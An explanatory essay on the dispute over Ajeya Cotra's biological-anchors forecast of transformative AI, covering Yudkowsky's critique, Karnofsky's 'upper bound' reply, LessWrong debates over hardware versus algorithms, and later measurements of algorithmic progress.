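# Responses to Yudkowsky's critique of biological anchors, including Scott Alexander's

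## The biological anchors forecast and Yudkowsky's objections

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, that forecasters use to estimate how much computation it will take to train an AI. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors for short. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the foundation had $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety, so its view of when transformative AI will arrive could affect how a large share of the field's funding was spent.

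Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, criticized the biological anchors method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is an imagined conversation between Yudkowsky, earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, replied on its behalf. Readers debated the critique in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reviewed the exchange two months later.

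In her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra described her numbers as "very much in flux" and not yet the foundation's institutional view. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), still called hers the forecast he found most informative, though he considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness.

### From a brain to a training cost

The method starts with an estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model using 2020 techniques. It then projects how much better algorithms and cheaper hardware would reduce the cost each year, and identifies the year in which somebody could afford the training. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation. During training, a neural network works through examples and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes far more computation than running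 the finished network.

Cotra puts the brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second, mainly from the number of its synapses and how often they fire. She guesses that an artificial network would need ten times as much, 10^16, and that it would have about 3×10^14 parameters if it kept the proportions of existing networks. The cost of training is then a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of running, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs. Cotra estimates α at about 0.8 based on experience with existing networks, so a network ten times larger needs roughly six times as many examples. H is the horizon, which she calls her biggest source of uncertainty.

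The horizon is how long the model has to run before the result shows whether it did well or badly. Alexander gives the examples of playing a slot machine, which has a horizon of one second, and starting a company, which might have a horizon of ten years. Cotra illustrates how the horizon affects training compute with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, training would take about 2×10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. She was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

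The horizon for transformative AI might be very long, because such a system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection tuned that ability over generations lasting months or years. The horizon could be shorter if human overseers reward steps that look promising without waiting for the outcome, or if the model learns short pieces of reasoning and strings them together. Cotra therefore splits her main estimate into short, medium and long horizons, with midpoints of about half a minute, nine hours and a year.

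| Anchor | Median in Cotra's report (FLOP) | Figure in Alexander's retelling (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 10^36 | 15% |
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 10^24 | 5% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10^33 | 10% |
| None of these suffices | – | – | 10% |

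The two sets of figures differ most for the human lifetime. Alexander's figure is 10^24 FLOP, the amount a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand, partly because the language model GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text without becoming transformative. She then gives less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because somebody would have built transformative AI and profited from it. These two steps bring her median to 10^28 FLOP.

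For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by the computation all animals perform at once, treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. For the genome anchor, she uses the 750 million bytes of human DNA as the parameter count and assumes a horizon of years. She doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact network, but keeps the figure as a guess at how much of the learning has to be long-horizon.

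According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor greatly underestimates the compute required. Cotra did not make it larger mainly because machine learning is already vastly more compute-efficient than evolution was. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which by her estimate is less than evolution used in one second.

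### From a cost to a date

Alexander uses a round figure of 10^33 FLOP for the training run. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the run would have cost about $10 quadrillion, which he estimates is twenty times all the money in the world. If the price of computation and the amount required each halve every 2.5 years, each halves eight times by 2040. Those sixteen halvings divide the cost by about 65,000, to about $150 billion. Cotra expects the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, reaching about $180 billion in 2040, so the run would become affordable at around that date.

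Cotra chose both halving times by judgement. The price of computation had recently been halving every three or four years, but she expected new chips to restore a faster trend. Hernandez and Brown had found that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system every sixteen months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years because human-level AI, unlike image recognition, is not a well-understood problem.

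The report as a whole gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Its median is later than the worked example's 2040 because the example assumes a fairly low compute requirement. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together carry only 35% of the weight, so the median requirement falls in the medium-horizon range, at about 3×10^34 FLOP. Repeating the calculation with that figure gives a date of about 2044. Cotra also caps spending on one run at 1% of GDP and limits how much better algorithms can reduce the compute needed. The long-horizon and evolution anchors put most of their probability later still. If no anchor suffices, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

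*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that Cotra's combined estimate of the computation required spans more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that she spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. Those inputs mattered because effective compute (computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grew faster than she assumed, as Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

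### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky has no doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, will come, but he denies that anyone can say when, at least until it is a couple of years away. In the dialogue, he says the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much hardware it takes to build AGI at any given level of that knowledge. The first can be graphed neatly, but nobody knows how to graph the other two.

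Yudkowsky and Cotra agree that the available hardware is rising and the hardware required for AI is falling, so the first must eventually reach the second. They disagree about whether anybody knows how much hardware is required today. Cotra estimates that amount from the anchors and uses measurements of algorithmic progress to estimate how fast it falls. Yudkowsky thinks biology gives no useful information about the amount. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, it would not yield a date, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. Combining several guesses at it, each with wide error bars, would not help.

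Yudkowsky argues that biology is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, using energy as an analogy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. If matching a resource that brains consume were a sound way to forecast AGI, energy should work as well as computation. Yudkowsky thinks the energy forecast looks absurd only because people know how differently brains and chips use power. People don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will use it, and he thinks that if they did, the computation forecast would look just as absurd.

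This objection applies most strongly to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which take their compute totals directly from nature. The three neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, mainly take the brain's computing speed from biology and estimate the rest of the compute from how real networks behave in training. Yudkowsky also rejects their figure of 10^16 FLOP per second and the number of training steps that goes with it, because he does not expect the first AGI to be that kind of system.

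Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve, steadily halving the computation required, and the imagined Open Philanthropy asks whether that already covers new ideas. Yudkowsky answers that the halving describes today's method becoming more efficient, but researchers want whatever is cheapest and works soonest, and will find a different method. In 1988, a programmer wrote a chess program that searched through possible moves and ran it without a vast training stage. In 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because the field had no standard way to get better results from far more computation. Huge training runs became normal only later, so nobody in 1988 could have estimated how much computation they would need. Three decades leave room for more such paradigm shifts. Even a modest advance within present methods would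 invalidate the calculation if it reduced the computation required much faster than Cotra's halving rate, which Yudkowsky also thinks fails when applied to past AI systems.

Yudkowsky adds that this kind of forecast has a bad record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's speed to predict strong AI by about 2010. A 2020 report with a forecast of about 2050 fits Platt's law, the half-joking rule that strong AI is always thirty years away. Yudkowsky grants that the failure of one such argument does not refute the next, but he objects that each new forecaster corrects the choice of biological quantity and still bases the forecast on a comparison with biology.

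Yudkowsky invents a character called Humbali, who argues that a poor estimate is better than none and that anyone unsure of their own view should lean towards it. Yudkowsky notes that Open Philanthropy never argued this way. Humbali also holds that doubt should spread a forecast out and so push its midpoint later, but doubt alone does not favour later dates. A forecast with a midpoint 50,000 years away would be spread very widely, but it would not be humble, because it would imply about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years.

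Yudkowsky declines to name a median year for AGI, though he admits that his behaviour implies one well before 2050. Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner because knowledge accumulates, so the best known way to build a mind needs less and less computation. He illustrates this with biological anchors. People who understood nothing about minds would have to rerun evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations by the figure he remembers. As they learn more, the computation required falls towards what it takes to run one brain. Gradient descent, the method of small corrections that trains today's networks, had already lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude, and he sees no reason for it to stop falling. He admits that this is a clever argument for people who will anchor on biology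 whatever he tells them, and not how he thinks about the question himself.

The imagined Open Philanthropy then points out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. If a big enough network trained with present methods would work, Cotra's figure is a soft upper bound, and the true computation requirement is probably lower. Her dates are then predictably too late, but her estimate is still informative. If such a network would not work, the true requirement might be higher than Cotra's figure, and Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling her dates predictably late. He suspects that it would not work, having expected the GPT design to stall not far beyond GPT-3 however much anyone enlarged it. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. The biological estimate, taken on its own terms, is very little evidence about when AGI will arrive, and her dates look too late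 on his own model of the field. He can therefore keep both opinions, but the flaws he finds in Bio Anchors no longer support the second, which rests on a model to which he attaches no numbers.

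## Open Philanthropy's reply that the forecast sets a rough upper limit

Karnofsky replied in December 2021, relying on a point that the imagined Open Philanthropy makes late in the dialogue, that Cotra's figure might be a soft upper bound. He sympathized with parts of the critique but thought most of it attacked assumptions that Cotra had not made. Yudkowsky treats Bio Anchors as a prediction that people will build transformative AI by training a brain-sized network with roughly today's methods. Karnofsky reads it as an estimate of when that one expensive route becomes affordable. If a paradigm shift opened a cheaper route first, AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's dates, but the dates would still be useful as a limit.

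### Bounding and pinpointing

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had already conceded most of the skeptics' objections to the method. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and take on broader work, until some combination of them automates enough of science and engineering. He contrasts Bio Anchors with a climate model, which is meant to estimate every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature. Bio Anchors leaves out factors that almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of getting the right training data, so it cannot identify the most likely year for transformative AI.

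What he thinks it can do is make some opinions hard to defend. He gives his own probabilities for three dates, with the range outside which he would struggle to see where somebody was coming from:

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

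Cotra's projections imply that by 2060 somebody could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had forty years to remove the other obstacles. By 2100 a project could pay for as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky finds the scenarios for 2036 concrete and plausible, but each needs several uncertain things to go right.

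Karnofsky gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, which is lower than his reasoning alone would give. He says he would be mildly surprised if it had not arrived by then, which on most subjects he would translate as 60% to 65%, but he lowers the figure because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. An even chance by 2060 is a weak upper bound on the date, and the ranges in the table are limits on what a reasonable person can believe. They are tight enough for his purpose of deciding whether to take the prospect seriously this century, but not for choosing between 2035 and 2055.

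Karnofsky supports his reading with passages from Cotra's report. She wrote that once the route she highlighted is affordable, somebody will plausibly develop transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route", and she applied this to AI paradigms not derived from machine learning. Alexander adds in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra thought a transition like the Industrial Revolution, driven by many interacting technologies, might be more likely than one driven by a single giant training run.

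That argument alone would make her probabilities too low and her dates too late. She still offered them as "a rough central estimate" because she also saw errors in the other direction. For a year as close as 2025, she expected the model to overstate the chance, since missing datasets, robustness testing or regulation could delay a project that had enough computing power. For 2075, she expected it to understate the chance, since researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. Some of her technical advisers were still fairly confident that the probabilities were too low. Cotra admitted that she was weighing "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" in her head.

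So Yudkowsky was wrong to suggest that Open Philanthropy had forgotten about new paradigms. But the same passages are a problem for Karnofsky's reply, because Cotra started from something like a bound and turned it back into a median by judging that the errors roughly cancel. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can know the median applies fully to that judgement.

The bound also depends on the computation-heavy route working at all. Karnofsky found only one passage in the dialogue that addresses this, where Yudkowsky suspects that an enlarged GPT would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky doesn't believe that the exact GPT design would produce transformative AI either, but he considers something not too far from it a strong contender, particularly with decades of further innovation. One commenter asked where that confidence came from, arguing that the first programmers could not have made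 an AI even with a computer as powerful as a brain, and that for all anyone knows machine learning needs a million times the brain's computation. Cotra has a partial answer, since three of her anchors extrapolate from how real networks respond to training and she reserves a 10% probability for the case where no anchor suffices. But those extrapolations estimate how much computation a network of a given size needs for training, not whether the trained network would be transformative. Karnofsky calls the claim that it would be "tentative and probably true", while Yudkowsky says it is probably false.

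### When a forecast from power use would make sense

Yudkowsky had argued that forecasting AGI from the brain's computation is no better than forecasting it from the brain's 20 watts. Karnofsky answers by describing a world in which he would want to see the forecast from watts. In that world:

- researchers could measure the power that goes into useful computing and leave out the waste;
- AI systems got steadily better as they used more of it;
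- their power use was just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's;
- they were just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which evolution probably had to solve and which programmers never managed to spell out as rules;
- they had shown roughly insect-like abilities at around the power use of an insect;
- no better measure with the same properties was available.

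He thinks computation is a better measure than power, and that extra power would be useful mainly for running more computation. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware.

This is a good answer to the charge that the two comparisons are equally arbitrary. Yudkowsky's argument starts from ignorance of how brains and future AIs use computation, but Karnofsky points to a correlation that people can observe without knowing the mechanism. The correlation is loose, though. One commenter asked how many bits of evidence it provides about the computation transformative AI will need, and Karnofsky's conditions don't yield a number. Insect-sized networks could match insects even if the first AGI needed a thousand times less computation than a brain, or a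 thousand times more.

### What a ceiling of 10^43 operations can support

Yudkowsky is most dismissive of the estimate of how much computation evolution used. He remembers it as 10^43 operations, while Cotra puts it at 10^41. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he calls it "just not a relevant fact". Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to reject the figure as a median, but he finds it hard to see how it could be irrelevant, because people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

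Under his reply, a commenter challenged the report's defenders to name one important claim that the number supports. One defender imagined somebody who has no idea whether AI is one year away or a thousand, and who then learns that in a certain year $1,000 will buy as much computation as all of evolution performed. Surely, the defender argued, that person should now expect AI sooner. The challenger replied that nobody has learned any such thing. The defender then calculated that 10^43 operations is roughly a year's work for a Matrioshka brain (a hypothetical swarm of computers that uses a star's entire energy output) and conceded that the challenger might have a point.

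Another defender thought the concession was a mistake, because an upper limit can be informative even if nobody ever reaches it. Suppose all governments ban AI experiments that use more than ten times the computation of today's largest, and somebody then proves that a hundred times would give human-level AI. Nobody will run the larger experiment, but timelines should still shorten, because a decade of research may reduce the computation needed from a hundred times to ten.

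The challenger thought this example was persuasive because the factor was small. Programmers can often make an algorithm ten times faster. But a reduction as large as the gap between evolution and a feasible training run comes from a different class of algorithm, and the amount of computation the old algorithm needed then doesn't indicate how much the new one will need. The challenger asked what would change if Cotra had estimated 10^60 operations.

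The answer was a piece of arithmetic. Suppose somebody knows only that 10^a operations are too few and 10^b are enough. A reasonable first guess spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between:

probability for each order of magnitude = 1 / (b − a)

Each order of magnitude gets 5% of the probability if the ceiling is twenty orders away, or 2.5% if it is forty away. By the same rule, a task that is possible with 10^43 operations and impossible with 10^23 has an even chance of being possible with 10^33. The defender admitted that the rule does not hold in every case. For a range from 2^(2^10) to 2^(2^100), the defender would put the middle near 2^(2^50), whereas an even spread over orders of magnitude would put it near 2^(2^99).

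The challenger was surprised that anyone accepted this, since it implies a 20% chance that the next four orders of magnitude bring AGI. That seemed far too high for any method derived from brute-force evolution, which achieves very little at such scales. Neural networks might reach AGI, the challenger argued, but evolution's upper limit does not apply to them, and they could improve for a while and then stop before reaching it. The defender replied that the rule covers the best method of any kind, and that 20% was a fine guess without other information. In the defender's experience with traditional algorithms, a slow method is often an important sign that a problem is solvable, and reductions such as from 10^40 steps to 10^30 are routine.

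I think the reply is right on the narrow point. If rerunning evolution would work, the method that needs the least compute cannot need more than rerunning evolution does, whatever class of algorithm it belongs to.

The gain is small, however, because moving the ceiling by twenty orders of magnitude only halves the chance for each order below it, and anybody who knows something about neural networks has stronger evidence than that. For the same reason, errors in the ceiling have little effect on the argument. Cotra counted the computation in animals' nervous systems but left out the computation needed to simulate their surroundings, which she thought was probably smaller, though without great confidence. If she was wrong by many orders of magnitude, the chance for each of the next few orders would fall by perhaps half.

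Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, raised a broader objection. He pictures evolution and human research as two paths through a space of possible designs. Because research uses insight and evolution doesn't, he argued, anyone predicting the length of one path from the other has to show that the two are connected. Another commenter thought they clearly are, because deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain. Shimi answered that reverse engineering is a very human way of searching and nothing like what evolution did.

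Yudkowsky's objection is serious for anyone who uses evolution's computation as a central estimate, since that assumes research will need a similar amount, but using it as an upper limit assumes only that research won't need more. Shimi expected even Yudkowsky to accept a complete simulation of evolution as an upper bound, but one too large, and too uncertain in how much detail it needs, to help predict dates.

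### The record of earlier forecasts

The dialogue also argues from history that earlier attempts at this kind of forecast failed and that the answer always comes out thirty years away. Karnofsky doubts that this pattern, known as Platt's law, fits either the past forecasts or Cotra's. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had read the same analysis and settled on fifteen years or less. These differences show that the method doesn't force anyone to thirty years, but they also show how much the answer depends on the reader's own judgement, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint.

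Matthew Barnett had plotted past predictions collected by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, and found Platt's law "pretty much empirically validated" for a half-joke. Karnofsky guessed from the same chart that a fitted trendline would put Bio Anchors more than thirty years out. Barnett ran the regression and agreed. He then removed every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary, because a few very distant forecasts can shift the trendline a lot. The fit to Platt's law improved, and the median forecast was 25 years out. Removing the longest forecasts was bound to lower the median, so the data support little more than a loose tendency to predict AI within a few decades.

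Shimi wrote that every argument in the dialogue would stand without the law, even if nobody had ever predicted that AI was thirty years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI timelines, thought the law mattered more. He read Yudkowsky as claiming that Cotra's model has enough adjustable parameters to produce almost any date, and that the date it gave was the result of bias. A long history of thirty-year forecasts would be some evidence of such a bias. Shimi replied that the dialogue presents the law as a quip, and that the imagined Open Philanthropy immediately objects to it.

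Moravec is the dialogue's main example of failure, but he may not have made the prediction Yudkowsky attributes to him, which is strong AI in about 2010. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, one reader objected that Moravec thought the research could properly start only once hardware was cheap, which he expected in the 2020s. Yudkowsky suggested that this was a revised view from 1998. Other commenters then checked Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. It projects that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach humanlike computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. One commenter cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. None of this amounts to a forecast of AGI in 2010, and it removes the clearest failure from Yudkowsky's list.

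Karnofsky defends Moravec even on the less favourable reading, a forecast of 2010 to 2020. He compares it with the usual attitude of the time, that strong AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, where he guesses Yudkowsky's median lies, Moravec's 1988 forecast would have missed by five to thirty years. Karnofsky finds that impressive for a technology with no roadmap. He concludes that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades, so giving it again does not count much against Cotra.

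Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, asked what Yudkowsky was comparing the method with. He argued that anyone who says a forecasting method never works should name another that did better, and the biological forecasts seemed to him to have done relatively well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the dialogue does point towards an alternative, if not very successfully. He added that good forecasters often cannot explain everything they do, and that a warning that some method fails can be useful without a replacement. Christiano accepted that somebody may know a better method without being able to describe it, but he still thought "the trick that never works" was an overstatement without evidence about how often it had worked. That seems right, since Yudkowsky advises expecting no good timing information until the end is in sight, and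 a policy of not naming dates has no record to compare with Moravec's.

### Whom the forecast should move

Karnofsky is addressing readers who start from the common intuition that transformative AI is far off. He thinks they have reason to reconsider because even very expensive routes to it may become affordable this century. He writes that Bio Anchors offers no affirmative argument for changing the minds of people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, as Yudkowsky does. It can still weaken the case for short timelines that rest on biology, such as the idea that AI will arrive once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime.

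This leaves little for Humbali, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue, to defend. Humbali thinks self-doubt should raise a forecast's entropy, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. Humbali therefore argues for later dates, because an earlier forecast packs its probability into fewer years. Yudkowsky asked readers to find the flaw in this argument before he gave his own answer, and several commenters found it.

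The most common reply, which Adele Lopez gave early on, was that a probability distribution already expresses its owner's uncertainty, so doubting it again without new evidence counts the same doubt twice. A commenter who agreed added that if Yudkowsky did discover a mistake in his reasoning, he should return to whatever he believed before he relied on it, and that earlier belief need not be more spread out. Another commenter showed arithmetically that higher entropy need not mean later dates. Moving some of the probability that Bio Anchors concentrates around 2050 to the next few years, where Cotra puts very little, makes the distribution flatter and its median earlier.

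Like Humbali's argument, Karnofsky's burden of proof pushes dates later for a generic reason. But it also needs a premise that Humbali leaves out, a starting view that transformative AI is unlikely to come soon. People who hold that view can reasonably lean towards it when their evidence is weak. Yudkowsky doesn't share this starting view, and Karnofsky doesn't ask him to adopt it.

One commenter said the burden reverses when people are deciding what to do. Those who believe AI is more than a generation away can easily put off preparing and will be unprepared if they are wrong, while those who prepare early lose less if AI comes late. Another commenter agreed and said they often act as though ten to fifteen years remain, partly because their work would matter most if that were true.

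## The LessWrong dispute over computing power and new ideas

Cotra's dates and Karnofsky's looser bound both depend on AI improving roughly in step with the computation researchers can afford. If most progress comes from new ideas, and those ideas arrive irregularly, trends in hardware prices would be little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. The main technical dispute in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* was whether progress depends more on computation or on new ideas.

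### The case for watching hardware

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk, wrote the highest-rated comment. He attributes AI progress to three inputs: computation, research labour and time. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, so he thinks forecasters should focus mostly on computation. He also attributes some apparent software progress to hardware, because more computation lets researchers run more experiments, refine the formulas chess programs use to judge positions, and adopt methods that only work well on large machines.

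He thought this was enough to shape a forecast. Companies were raising their spending so quickly that the next decade would close much of the gap between the computing power used in existing training runs and an amount that should be more than enough for AGI. That decade should therefore get a large share of the probability, and later years should get less if hardware stops improving. He also thought AGI was less likely to come from a network smaller than an insect's brain than from a mid-sized one. Shimi objected that insects only show what evolution could do with that much computation, and that a better designer might do far more.

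Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned the step from slow growth in labour to a small role for ideas. Capability depends on two things that change over time:

capability(t) = f(algorithms(t), computation(t))

Labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so a field with a constant number of researchers still has better algorithms every year. Comparing the growth of labour and computation therefore doesn't show how much f depends on algorithms. Shulman replied that other evidence does, including tests of old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, and studies of what happened when chip improvements slowed or when graphics processors became available for general computing. In his reading, hardware accounted for more of the improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, though software contributed too.

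Kosoy asked how that could pass some obvious tests. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, relied on neural networks. Could alpha-beta pruning, the classic way of searching through moves, match it if given a reasonable advantage in computation? Could support vector machines, a popular method before deep learning, match modern image recognition? Could any amount of computation make a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that turned users' sentences into canned replies, as good as GPT-3?

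Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered that each algorithm improves with more computation within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. A new algorithm may be only modestly better within the old one's range. Its larger contribution is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. Xu would therefore credit most of the later gains to hardware, even though the new algorithm made it possible to use that hardware.

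This explains why Eliza never becomes GPT-3, but it makes the division of credit between computing power and new ideas depend partly on how one counts. Kosoy pointed out that it also requires researchers to find a good algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists, and performance to rise smoothly with computation even as one algorithm replaces another. She saw no reason to expect such smoothness across very different algorithms.

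She accepted that Xu's picture could support biological anchors as upper bounds. But Cotra's neural-network anchors assume a brain-sized network trained with modern algorithms. On Xu's account, those algorithms might stop scaling before they reach that size, and the computing power needed to train their successors might depend on size in a completely different way.

Xu answered by measuring the requirement in 2020 computation and assuming that later algorithms would reduce it at a fairly predictable rate. Kosoy asked what that unit means if 2020 algorithms would need an astronomical amount of computation to produce transformative AI. Kokotajlo thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and asked what would stop the designs he had sketched for using it from working. His reply answers Kosoy's objection only for people who share his judgement, and Xu agreed that the original requirement was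 the hardest part to estimate.

### Two answers from chess

Chess is a cleaner test because old programs still run and their strength is easy to measure. Christiano cited experiments by Michael Hippke that compare Fritz, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. He avoided the newest Stockfish versions because they contain neural networks, and he wanted to compare only the computation used during play.

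Modern software would have let a team win in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner did, and modern hardware would have cut that spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. Software therefore looks several times less important than hardware. But software looks much more important if the target is the performance of 2015, because more computation alone can't make the old programs that strong.

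Both results follow from the same pair of curves. Each program gets stronger with more computation, but the old program's curve flattens earlier. The gain from software is the computation the old program needs to reach a given strength divided by the computation the new one needs, and this ratio grows as the target strength rises.

Christiano used the 1995 comparison to ask how much a project would gain from being twenty years ahead of its rivals in software. Forecasting AGI is more like the 2015 comparison, since no existing program has reached the target level. In that case, the old method's curve may give little idea of how much computing power the eventual method will need.

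Charlie Steiner, another commenter, showed how the balance can also change over time. He guessed from the graph that chess strength rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, plus a steady contribution from software. Leaving out constants, and letting computation grow exponentially:

strength = log(log(computation)) + t, with computation = e^t

rate of improvement = 1/t + 1

The 1/t term comes from hardware and the 1 term from software. Hardware contributes more at first, but its contribution shrinks while software's stays the same. Steiner warned that other problems may behave differently. He argued that cheaper computation alone doesn't show that hardware drives progress, because each further gain in performance may require many times more computation.

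Shulman answered that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, which suggests that much of the work on software adapts it to bigger machines. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats historical programs given equal resources, except on computers too old to have enough memory for it. He agreed that software adapts to hardware, but he thought advances in software could change the hardware needed for AGI by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than chips improve.

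### Yudkowsky's test against the past

Yudkowsky applied a similar test to Cotra's report. If algorithmic progress halves the computation required every two or three years, older methods should match newer ones with modestly more computation. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, about one halving after the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. So researchers should have been able to match it with pre-transformer methods and about twice the computation. AlphaGo came a decade after 2006, or three to four halvings, so the methods of 2006 should have reached professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. Yudkowsky expected readers to find both conclusions absurd.

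Kokotajlo guessed that Open Philanthropy would call the halving time an average, with some tasks improving much faster. Cotra replied by explaining what she had measured. She imagines a team about the size of AlphaGo's starting work on a task in a given year, with a few years, perhaps two to five, and unlimited money, even more than exists in the world. The requirement for that year is the amount of computation the team would buy under the cheapest plan it could find. She called the definition convoluted, but it was the best she had after about ten hours of thought.

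This definition allows the team to invent new methods. A team that started just before the transformer was invented might have come up with it, so the report does not imply that the older methods could have matched GPT-2 with twice the computation. Cotra thought such a team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios.

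Her reply answers the test as Yudkowsky stated it, but it makes the forecast harder to check, because nobody can observe what a team with unlimited money would have invented in 2006. Hernandez and Brown, whose image-recognition study informed Cotra's halving time, measured only published methods. Her definition also makes the requirement for 2020 depend on part of Yudkowsky's question, since somebody has to judge whether a rich team could have invented, within about five years, whatever transformative AI needs.

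Kokotajlo thought a halving time of 2.5 years was too slow if it included the important ideas that arrive about once a decade. Shimi read Yudkowsky as saying that 2.5 years is too fast for most periods, since large gains come mainly after a paradigm shift. The two views are compatible, and Kokotajlo agreed that ordinary progress is probably slower than Cotra's rate and occasional breakthroughs much faster, which makes the average hard to predict.

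### How the transformer's advantage grows

Later measurements support this uneven picture. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. At small scales, all the improvements they tested or found in the literature together accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

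They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale:

| Point of comparison | Transformer's advantage in computation |
|---|---|
| Lower accuracy level in the experiments | 7.9 times |
| Higher accuracy level in the experiments | 29 times |
| Computing budgets of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Computing budgets of 2023, by extrapolation | 352 times |

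The last row uses an early transformer recipe and leaves out later refinements, which barely changed how fast performance improved with scale. In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with computation.

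These results support both sides. They fit Xu's account closely, because the new design had a modest advantage on small budgets and a large one on big budgets. They also support Shulman's view that much software progress depends on hardware. If computing budgets stopped growing, part of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too. Cotra, however, projects prices, spending and algorithms separately. But a new design accounts for most of the gain, and nobody could have predicted it from a graph of hardware prices. Small experiments would also have understated its value. For Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test, a factor of about 77 is a better guess than two if older methods had to do the work without new inventions.

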